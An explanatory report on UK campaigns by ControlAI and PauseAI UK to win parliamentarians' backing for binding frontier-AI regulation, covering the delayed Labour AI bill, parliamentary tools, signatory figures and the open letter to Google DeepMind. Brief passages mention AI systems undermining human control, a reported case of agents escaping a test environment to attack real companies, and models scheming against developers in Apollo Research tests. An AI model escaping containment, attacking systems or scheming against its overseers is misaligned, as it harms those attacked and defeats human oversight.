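# AI safety campaigns to win UK parliamentarians' support for binding rules on frontier AI

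## The promised AI bill and how backbenchers can press for it

Since late 2024, UK campaign groups have been asking MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the devolved legislatures to call for a law on the most powerful AI systems. Labour promised such a law in its manifesto for the 2024 general election, which it won. By early December 2026, after a change of Prime Minister, the government had still not introduced a bill. The campaigners' demands range from compulsory safety testing, which is roughly what Labour had in mind, to a ban on some kinds of AI. Most of the politicians they approach sit outside government and have very few ways to force a minister to act, though they have many ways to embarrass one.

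### Frontier AI, superintelligence and binding regulation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, draft a contract and answer a medical question without separate training for each. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model at the frontier in 2024 was well behind by 2026, so anyone drafting a law has to include a threshold or test of capability and then keep it up to date.

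Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is a hypothetical AI that would outperform humans across most fields. Definitions set the threshold differently. In a briefing for a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, the House of Lords Library defined it as AI that outcompetes humans in all cognitive tasks. The Labour MP Alex Sobel used damage to national security as the measure in his September 2026 bill to prohibit superintelligence.

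Most of the campaigning is driven by fear of losing control of AI. The Library's briefing describes passive and active forms of this loss. In the passive form, people stop supervising AI systems properly because the systems' decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, or because people trust them too much. In the active form, a system undermines human control, either because somebody designed it to or because its goals differ from what its developers intended. The Library reported a consensus among experts that existing systems could not yet do this, though some showed rudimentary versions of the necessary abilities. That assessment soon looked out of date, because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and launched cyber-attacks on real companies, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

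Binding regulation means legal duties that a public body can enforce by fining a company or taking it to court, unlike voluntary commitments, which a company can drop at any time. Such duties can be heavy or light, and the ones Labour proposed were fairly light. Before the election, the party planned to put the big companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into statute and to make frontier developers release their safety data, according to *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, a guide to the parties' plans by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

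### The pledge and its postponements

In its June 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" to make sure AI is built and used safely. On 17 July 2024, the King read out the government's legislative plans in the King's Speech, which opens each parliamentary session. He said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to regulate the developers of the strongest AI models. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, finds this wording "somewhat more tentative" than the manifesto's, which seems right because a government can spend years seeking to establish legislation without producing any.

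At a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to legislate within the next year. Tech Monitor reported that the bill would make the voluntary agreements on model testing legally binding and turn the government's AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. On 21 November a minister repeated the commitment to "new, binding requirements" in a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reports that Kyle assured MPs in early December that developers would face no stricter testing conditions under the law than under the voluntary code. The bill, which Labour then failed to deliver, would therefore have made the companies' promises legally binding but left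 their content largely unchanged.

The delays came one at a time, and not always with an announcement:

- End of 2024. A draft bill had been due by then and none appeared. No minister announced the slip. By March 2025 the expected date was summer 2025 "if at all", in the words of Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's note.
- 13 January 2025. Kyle's department, responding to an independent report called the AI Opportunities Action Plan, said it would consult on legislation. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives the planned date as spring 2025. Spring passed without a consultation.
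- 31 March 2025. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written answer that the consultation would come "in due course".
- 7 June 2025. The Guardian reported that Kyle had dropped the short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one, which would also deal with copyright, in the next session. That meant a wait of at least a year, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, and the new bill would not be ready in time for the next King's Speech.
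- 17 November 2025. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister in the Lords, answered a direct question by saying that she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill", as the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records.
- 3 December 2025. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle in the September reshuffle, told the Commons science and technology committee that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" and not "a big all-encompassing bill". She did not expect an overarching AI bill in the session due to start in mid-2026, wrote Hersey (2025), in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*.
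- 19 January 2026. Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, replied to a written question about the bill's timetable that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions".
- 13 May 2026. The King's Speech contained no AI bill. AI came up only at the edges, chiefly in a Regulating for Growth Bill that would let businesses test new products under relaxed rules, as Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes.

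The proposed bill changed during these delays. In 2024 it was a narrow measure on frontier safety. By mid-2025 it had become a broad bill that also covered copyright, and by December 2025 Kendall was talking about separate measures for separate problems, with children's online safety among the first. Ministers gave various reasons for the delays, including staying aligned with the United States and the adequacy of existing law. None of these ministers formally withdrew the manifesto pledge, so campaigners could still argue that they were only asking Labour to do what it had promised, an argument Labour backbenchers can comfortably make.

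Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026, and the new government did not introduce a bill either. Another King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, according to the commentary on Mondaq. The government can introduce a bill that its King's Speech left out, but it would need the political will and the parliamentary time.

### What stood in place of a law

Britain has no statute on AI as a technology. Instead, existing regulators apply existing law to whatever people use AI for. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority covers banks and insurers, and Ofcom covers online safety. *AI regulation in the UK*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes this as regulating AI in the context of its use. The Conservative government set out the approach in a 2023 white paper, and Labour kept it but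 changed the emphasis. The Conservatives had wanted regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, while under Labour's action plan of January 2025 they were to promote AI innovation in their sectors (Bird & Bird, *AI regulation in the UK*).

Regulating use has the obvious advantage that the Office for Nuclear Regulation knows more about reactors than any general AI regulator would, but it also leaves gaps. In evidence from December 2025, published by UK Parliament, Kendall said she had asked officials whether the Online Safety Act covered all AI chatbots, and they had concluded that it did not. The gap is wider for frontier AI, because the worry concerns what a company builds and releases, before any hospital or bank has used it. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies this as the gap that Labour promised to fill in 2024. The Tony Blair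 Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes the more practical complaint that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical staff to deal with AI even within their own sectors.

Two arrangements apply to the developers, and both are voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess severe risks from its models and at what threshold a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. The companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them, and no public body can penalise a company that signed and then did nothing. The British government followed up with a conference in San Francisco that November, where developers were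 to present their frameworks, according to the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*.

The other arrangement is testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The Sunak government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Labour renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, often before release, and research ways of keeping AI systems under human control. They can test a model only if its developer agrees. Ministers said in November 2024 and again in January 2025 that they would put the institute on a statutory footing, but they have not done so. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that regulators could neither test AI systems before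 release nor stop the release of a system that posed unacceptable risks. If the Mondaq commentary is right, Anthropic had recently decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release, which British law did not require it to do.

### What a parliamentarian outside government can force

A government with a Commons majority controls most of the Commons timetable and wins nearly all the votes. This limits what peers and backbenchers (MPs who are neither ministers nor opposition frontbenchers) can do. Members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have no vote at Westminster.

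Public statements and open letters have no standing in parliamentary procedure, and ministers can ignore them without breaking any rule. An early day motion is only slightly more formal. An MP submits a short motion for debate on an unspecified "early day", and other MPs sign it to show support, but these motions are almost never debated. Ministers don't sign them and have no duty to reply.

Ministers must respond to questions and debates, but their responses need not be informative. When an MP asked for the bill's timetable on 12 January 2026, Narayan's reply a week later did not give one (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, a minister must attend each debate and give the closing speech, but MPs cannot vote on the topic. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed secured a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety, held on 10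 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, 2025). Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, said in the debate that her committee would hold Kendall to what she had told it a week earlier about legislating.

Her committee is a better way to press the government than the debate was. Select committees can call ministers and company executives to give evidence, question them at length and publish recommendations. By convention the government replies to these recommendations, but it can reject all of them.

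Amendments are the first of these tools that can change the law. When a government bill is going through Parliament, any MP or peer can propose an addition that falls within the bill's subject. In the Commons, the chair chooses which amendments MPs will vote on. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024, so an amendment that ministers oppose needs a very large Labour rebellion to pass there. In the Lords, no party has a majority and governments lose votes regularly, but the Commons can reverse the result, as it did with the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025. Peers had voted to make AI firms disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, but the Commons prevailed after the two Houses sent the bill back and forth, as HSF Kramer summarises. Many amendments never reach a vote because the member proposes them to make a minister state a position on the record, and withdraws them once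 the minister has. The March 2026 proposal to let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency, known as NC12 for "new clause 12", was an amendment of this kind to a government bill.

A private member's bill lets a parliamentarian who is not a minister propose a whole law. One way for MPs to introduce one is the ballot, which each session gives twenty MPs first claim on the thirteen Fridays that the Commons sets aside for such bills. Another is the Ten Minute Rule, under which an MP speaks for up to ten minutes at a prime time of day, one opponent may reply for as long, and the House decides whether to let the bill in. The speech gets attention, but the bill then queues behind the balloted ones on a Friday, and if time runs out before its turn, a single MP can stop it by calling "object". A&O Shearman's *UK AI policy developments and where next* attributes the low success rate of private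 members' bills to this shortage of time, which only the government can relieve.

The Conservative peer Lord Holmes has already provided a test case with his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which he introduced in 2023 to create a central AI authority. It passed the Lords and reached the Commons, but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI regulation in the UK*. He introduced it again on 4 March 2025, but according to RPC's *Part 1*, it got no further than its first reading, the formal stage at which a clerk reads out the title.

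### The three organisations

ControlAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, wants binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and a ban on developing superintelligence. By December 2025 it had the public support of more than 100 parliamentarians, according to the House of Lords Library.

PauseAI UK is the British branch of PauseAI, a volunteer movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023. Its members want a halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe.

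The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank that advises the government on extreme risks and does not run mass campaigns. Its early work on AI includes *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a 2023 guide for British policymakers written with CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre.

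## ControlAI: briefing parliamentarians one by one and asking them to sign

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, first in their own countries and then by international agreement. In Britain, its staff ask politicians for a meeting, explain why they think superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and then ask them to sign a short public statement. Signatories call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but the statement does not mention a ban.

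### Why ControlAI wants a ban

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity" in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 article for the radio station LBC. He argues that nobody could control such systems and that they could overpower a government and its security institutions, whichever country they came from. In his view, every state therefore has a reason to stop every other state from building them.

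ControlAI therefore describes the same danger as both an extinction risk and a national security risk. Extinction is the worst outcome, but it is a strange subject to raise with an MP who is dealing with constituents' complaints about local services. National security is more familiar, because governments already have ministers, budgets and agencies for it.

Miotti does not want to restrict the rest of AI, which he calls vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. He says the draft bill that ControlAI has shown to US congressional offices would let work on it continue. The distinction is hardest to make for general-purpose frontier models, which help with science and medicine and are also what companies hope to turn into superintelligence.

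The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had by then called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti answered that a slower route to superintelligence would do nothing about the extinction threat. This is true only if nobody learns to control superintelligence in the extra time, which ControlAI assumes. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with UK parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". Others who want a halt make a weaker claim. According to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, an open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition until scientists agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported it.

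### The three paragraphs

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* can be read in half a minute. In the first paragraph, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The quotation comes from a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed that statement, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On a literal reading of this paragraph, politicians who sign ControlAI's statement agree only that these people said this, but ControlAI counts their signatures as recognition of the risk itself.

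Readers can easily mistake the experts' warning for an endorsement of the campaign. The Epoch Times reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that Hinton and Bengio backed ControlAI's campaign, then issued a correction.

The MPs and parliamentary staff who first saw ControlAI's text said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. García Martínez almost believed them, but she kept the word because she thought softening it would misrepresent the experts. More than 100 parliamentarians had nevertheless signed by February 2026. It probably helped that the text attributes the warning to experts, since a nervous MP can point to the Nobel laureates.

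In the second paragraph, the signatories give their own view that specialised AIs, such as those used in science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services", while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The second claim is the boldest in the statement because it uses "would" rather than "could".

The request comes in the third paragraph, which states that Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks if the government keeps its promise of "binding regulation", which Labour made in its 2024 manifesto. The paragraph gives no detail about the law, so the request would be met by either the light testing duties that Peter Kyle had in mind in 2024 or a ban on superintelligence.

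### The Direct Institutional Plan

The signatures are part of a larger strategy that ControlAI published as *The Direct Institutional Plan* after a three-month trial with UK parliamentarians. Under the plan, campaigners first design policies to stop the development of superintelligence and of the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone relevant to the democratic process, including legislators, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a position on those policies.

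ControlAI drew its own policies from *A Narrow Path*, a set of proposals it published in 2024. A country following them would:

- ban the deliberate development of superintelligence;
- prohibit dangerous capabilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking;
- make companies show, before they run an AI, that it will not use a forbidden capability;
- license the development of advanced AI.

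Countries that adopt such laws would then press for an international treaty. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Miotti compares this with nuclear non-proliferation, where states inspect and sanction one another. He argues that governments will accept the burdens of such a system only if they take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war. He thinks awareness of the danger barely exists among politicians or the public, so he starts by raising it.

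Anyone can follow the plan, with or without ControlAI. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* includes the principle that campaigners should be open about their strategy and beliefs. This openness matters because the group asks for regulation as a step towards a ban.

In Britain, ControlAI has spent far more time with backbench MPs and peers than with ministers. The most detailed account of its work is an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. They disclose this conflict of interest and that ControlAI commented on their draft. From government transparency records, they counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. As they concede, the comparison overstates ControlAI's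 disadvantage a little, because the companies were seeking to influence ministers and ControlAI mostly was not, though it did brief the Prime Minister's office.

### From a cold email to parliamentary action

ControlAI describes its recruitment as a funnel with five stages, which lgonza lists as cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action.

García Martínez describes the early stages in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). At first she looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began emailing those without one. Many did not reply. She kept writing to them because she thought getting an answer depended largely on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She reports that nobody got angry and some people thanked her. After each meeting, she tried to ask for the name of a colleague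 who might be interested.

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and some peers have none. Many of the parliamentarians she briefed therefore had little knowledge or staff support to help them check what she said.

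She opens by handing over the list of people who signed the 2023 statement and letting the parliamentarian read the names. If she began by asserting that AI could kill everyone, she would have to prove it on the spot, as a stranger from a campaign group. She then explains that developers train an AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software, and that they understand the result poorly. As evidence that this can go wrong, she cites experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in which models schemed against their developers' intentions. She also quotes Kyle, who told the 2025 Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

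García Martínez argues that AI developers should have to prove their systems are safe, as companies in other dangerous industries do. Engineers must show that a bridge will bear its load before anyone drives across it, and drug companies must complete clinical trials before selling a medicine. This is a good argument for licensing, but it does not by itself justify a ban, since a company that proves its drug safe may sell it. To justify a ban, ControlAI adds that no developer could pass such a test for superintelligence.

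Some parliamentarians object that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern but replies that scientists without that motive give the same warning, including Hinton, who left Google to speak out. She adds that some employees risked losing shares worth millions by speaking out. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project. When she hears arguments like this, she asks whether boards always prevent harm, and she finds that most people quickly see the problem with the argument.

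She also brings press articles and opinion polls. In a YouGov survey that ControlAI jointly commissioned, 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 79% wanted a UK AI regulator. Neither question was about prohibiting superintelligence.

The briefer asks the parliamentarian to sign at the end of the meeting. García Martínez puts little weight on compliments, because parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time. She gives more weight to a signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to host an event.

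Parliamentarians who sign can still be unsure what to do next. One interrupted a briefing to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now raises practical steps earlier in the conversation.

The next step is usually to speak publicly. By lgonza's count, the briefings had led to 20 public statements on extinction risk from superintelligence by May 2026. Hunt argued for an international moratorium in an article timed for an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In July 2026, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the push through ControlAI for official recognition of AI as a security threat, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026).

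Parliamentary action is the last stage. Peers held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026, one of them on an international moratorium. ControlAI worked with Sobel on the shutdown amendment, NC12, as it explains in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. According to Mondaq, ControlAI also drafted the bill he introduced in September.

### Emails from constituents

ControlAI also runs an online tool that helps members of the public write to their MPs. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by the time of lgonza's assessment. In that assessment, lgonza credits the emails with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. That rate is low compared with the briefings, although each email costs ControlAI almost nothing.

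The direct count may understate the emails' effect. García Martínez thinks they made the issue more prominent for MPs and helped the campaign grow faster after its first 40 or 50 supporters. Nobody has measured this, and most of the emailing came in the second half of 2025, when the campaign was also growing for other reasons.

### How many signed, and how fast

About three people did the UK parliamentary work, out of a staff that ranged from 9 to 15 during 2025 and early 2026. Miotti's impact report calls the budget small compared to the scale of the problem. ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

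According to lgonza's assessment, the campaign began in December 2024, when ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about a third of them, roughly two dozen, had signed. The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 on 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The latest figure is from July 2026, when Sobel wrote on PoliticsHome that he had joined a coalition of "over 125 parliamentarians". If that number was current, few people had signed since May.

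García Martínez recalls that the first ten signatures were the hardest to get. Growth was then steady until the list reached 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing colleagues and wary MPs could see names they trusted. In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The totals fit her account of 2025, but recruitment then slowed. About 75 people signed in the seven months to December, and at most 25 in the next five. The most receptive politicians may have signed first. ControlAI had also made policy change its priority for 2026, which left its small team less time for recruitment.

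The campaign's apparent speed depends on the starting date. lgonza divides 125 signatures by sixteen months to get about 94 a year, and uses that rate to rank ControlAI near the top of a group of British campaigns. But García Martínez was already briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024, before systematic outreach began in November. Counting from September gives about twenty months and a rate of about 75 signatures a year.

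ControlAI's success rate in meetings rose from about one in three in May 2025 to about 48.5% a year later. The later figure covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before meeting its staff, and excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting started. It also leaves out people who ignored ControlAI's emails, who were presumably less sympathetic than those who agreed to a 45-minute meeting.

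Meetings alone do not seem to explain all 125 signatures. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, which at a signing rate of 48.5% would yield about 78 signatures, nearly 50 too few. Some meetings were follow-ups or involved only a politician's staff, so the real gap is probably wider. The devolved legislatures show the same pattern. By February 2026, García Martínez had given about 30 introductory briefings there, and by May 32 members had signed. A good number probably signed without a briefing, though it is possible that nearly everyone she briefed said yes.

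### Who signed

The table covers 120 names from ControlAI's public list as it stood in mid-May 2026.

| Legislature | Signatories | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | Labour 25, SNP 5, Green 4, Plaid Cymru 4, Conservative 3, Liberal Democrat 1, Alliance 1, SDLP 1 |
| House of Lords | 44 | Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and crossbench peers, and two bishops |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | SNP, Green, Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat |
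| Senedd (Welsh Parliament) | 9 | Labour, Plaid Cymru, Conservative |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | Alliance, SDLP, People Before Profit |

Labour MPs made up 25 of the 44 who had signed, but that was only about 6% of the 411 Labour MPs elected in 2024. The campaign did best in the small parties, and all four Plaid Cymru MPs and all four Greens elected that year had signed. Support was cross-party, but the two largest opposition parties contributed only four MPs, three of the 121 Conservatives and one of the 72 Liberal Democrats. No Reform UK MP had signed.

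The figures for the devolved legislatures may also have gone out of date quickly, because Scotland and Wales were due to elect new parliaments two days after the 5 May count.

Several of the signatories are former ministers. Lord Browne of Ladyton was defence secretary under the last Labour government, Anneliese Dodds was a minister under Starmer until early 2025, and Sir John Whittingdale was a Conservative culture secretary. Viscount Camrose was minister for AI under Rishi Sunak, whose government chose not to legislate, so his signature amounts to a change of position.

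### Asking for regulation while seeking a ban

The statement stops short of ControlAI's goal because, García Martínez writes, its purpose was to raise awareness and build a group of lawmakers who wanted to tackle the problem. As they came to understand the problem better, ControlAI could talk to them about solutions, and "specifically, the case for a prohibition".

This explanation fits what ControlAI was publishing at the time. The Direct Institutional Plan, published when the campaign had only just over 20 supporters, puts a ban on superintelligence first in its list of policies, so any MP's researcher could have found the proposal. But the plan's second step is to get people to take a stance on specific policies, and the statement names none of those on the list, so a parliamentarian who has only signed it has not yet taken the position ControlAI wants.

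Some signatories, including Sobel and Hunt, have gone on to call publicly for a halt to superintelligence. A Labour contributor's LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), presents the manifesto pledge as grounds for an AI bill that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. When the list passed 100 names, City AM reported that Camrose instead wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, so that developers would have to test them and fit off switches. This is ordinary regulation, and it is as consistent with the statement as a halt would be.

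ControlAI is blunter with the public than with parliamentarians. Its page on its UK work invites constituents to use the email tool to call for legislation prohibiting superintelligence, so an MP who has signed a request for regulation may then receive emails asking for a ban.

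## PauseAI UK: constituents' emails and the open letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK wants governments to agree on a worldwide pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. It asks its members to write to their own MPs and to demonstrate, whereas ControlAI relies on a few staff who brief parliamentarians. In its best-known campaign in Parliament, PauseAI UK asked for much less than a pause. In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians signed its open letter urging Google DeepMind to keep safety promises the company had already made.

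### A pause by treaty, and the volunteers who ask for it

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's director, Joseph Miller (2026), describes the agreement that he and his fellow campaigners want. An international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI. The veto would give bargaining power to countries that fear missing out on the benefits. Miller thinks governments could enforce a pause because the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. He leaves the drafting of a treaty to others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit.

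A pause would cover more than ControlAI's ban, because it would stop companies from training the next frontier model even if nobody expected that model to be superintelligent.

MPs generally deal only with their own constituents, so PauseAI UK has its members write to them. Its PauseAI London group has held online sessions, roughly monthly, where supporters email their MPs together. This method needs people in many constituencies, and PauseAI UK has few volunteers. Miller counts about 20 who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably turn up when asked. That is about one reliable volunteer for every six or seven constituencies, and he would like 20 in each. Staff and activities cost around £100,000 a year. The international organisation, PauseAI Global, had paid for all of it but could do so only until mid-2026.

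### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The company did not publish a model card, a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that a spokesperson had promised a card and said Google had tested the model before release. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether AISI had also tested it.

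On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different explanation for the missing card, saying that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow at the full launch. TIME later pointed out that Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users by that date.

The card appeared on 16 April, with only a short section on safety. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with test results, which showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. According to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google did not name them in its technical reports up to June either, or state whether any government had been involved.

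On 30 June, before the open letter, PauseAI members staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, as Loubser reported for the Islington Tribune in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the organisers call a moratorium their ultimate goal, but they made three more modest demands of the company. The letter included the same three demands.

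### The letter of 29 August 2025

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, of a "failure to honour" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it signed in Seoul. The accusation rests mainly on two commitments. In the first, developers agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the eighth, they agree to explain "how, if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment.

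PauseAI argues in its background document that Google broke the first commitment in spirit and the eighth explicitly. The distinction is fair. The words "as appropriate" in the first commitment leave companies a lot of room, and the document shows only that Google published late and did not mention outside tests at first, not that it skipped testing before release. The eighth commitment leaves less room. Because it includes the words "if at all", Google could have complied by announcing that no government had tested the model, but it declined to answer. Nolan and Kahn note that the commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, but saying whether AISI had tested the model seems unlikely to have done either.

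The letter asks Google DeepMind to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label the company puts on it;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each release, which government agencies and outside groups tested the model, and when.

PauseAI UK's volunteers emailed their MPs to ask them to sign the open letter to Google DeepMind. The press reported 60 signatories at publication, and the list later grew to 63: 14 MPs, 22 peers and 27 members of the devolved legislatures. Peers have no constituents, so the group must have reached them some other way.

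The best-known signers included Lord Browne, who also signed ControlAI's statement, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that invites the public to report back when the brakes fail. The MPs ranged from the Greens to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, who said that Google "must come clean". All four Green MPs and all four Plaid Cymru MPs signed, but only three Labour MPs did, so the list gave ministers little reason to fear a rebellion by their own MPs.

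### What Google DeepMind admitted, and what it changed

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports the same defence. But Google told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March. It named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

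So the British government's testers received the model after the British public did. They could look for dangerous abilities and report them to Google, but not before people outside the company had access. This admission is the letter's clearest result, since in April Google had refused to discuss AISI's role.

The dispute over the word "deployment" may explain how Google could claim that it had complied. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares developers' practices, lists the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google gave outside testers as "Preview 05-06". That presumably means 6 May, six weeks after the first public release. Testing in May counts as testing before deployment only if the earlier "experimental" and "preview" releases do not count as deployment.

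Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi noted that it published the model card and safety results at release. Miller writes that AISI had access before deployment this time, and TechRound reported that Google listed the institute among the bodies that had checked the model. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* promised that safety testers would get access to Deep Think, a more powerful mode of Gemini 3, before paying subscribers did.

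Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests by outside groups on a similar earlier version of the model, but still refers to the groups only as "third party evaluator(s)". On 11 December, in a post about an expanded partnership with AISI, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of its models, including Gemini 3. By combining the two documents, a reader could work out much of what the letter had asked Google to state plainly, though not the dates of each test.

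Miller calls AISI's earlier access to Gemini 3 Pro notable but does not claim credit for it. The letter may well have helped, but Google had given AISI access to previous generations of Gemini before the lapse, so it may simply have resumed its old practice. Journalists had also been criticising the company since April, months before any parliamentarian signed.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in April 2026, makes no firm commitment to involve outside parties. It lists their involvement "where required or appropriate" as a core component of such frameworks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, judged the revision an improvement overall but found that it still relied on the company's own judgment, with "limited external accountability".

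### Why DeepMind, when others disclosed less?

Several rivals had worse records. When the letter came out, Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Meta's card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's. OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025 and published its report 22 days late, as Google did with its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had also declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model.

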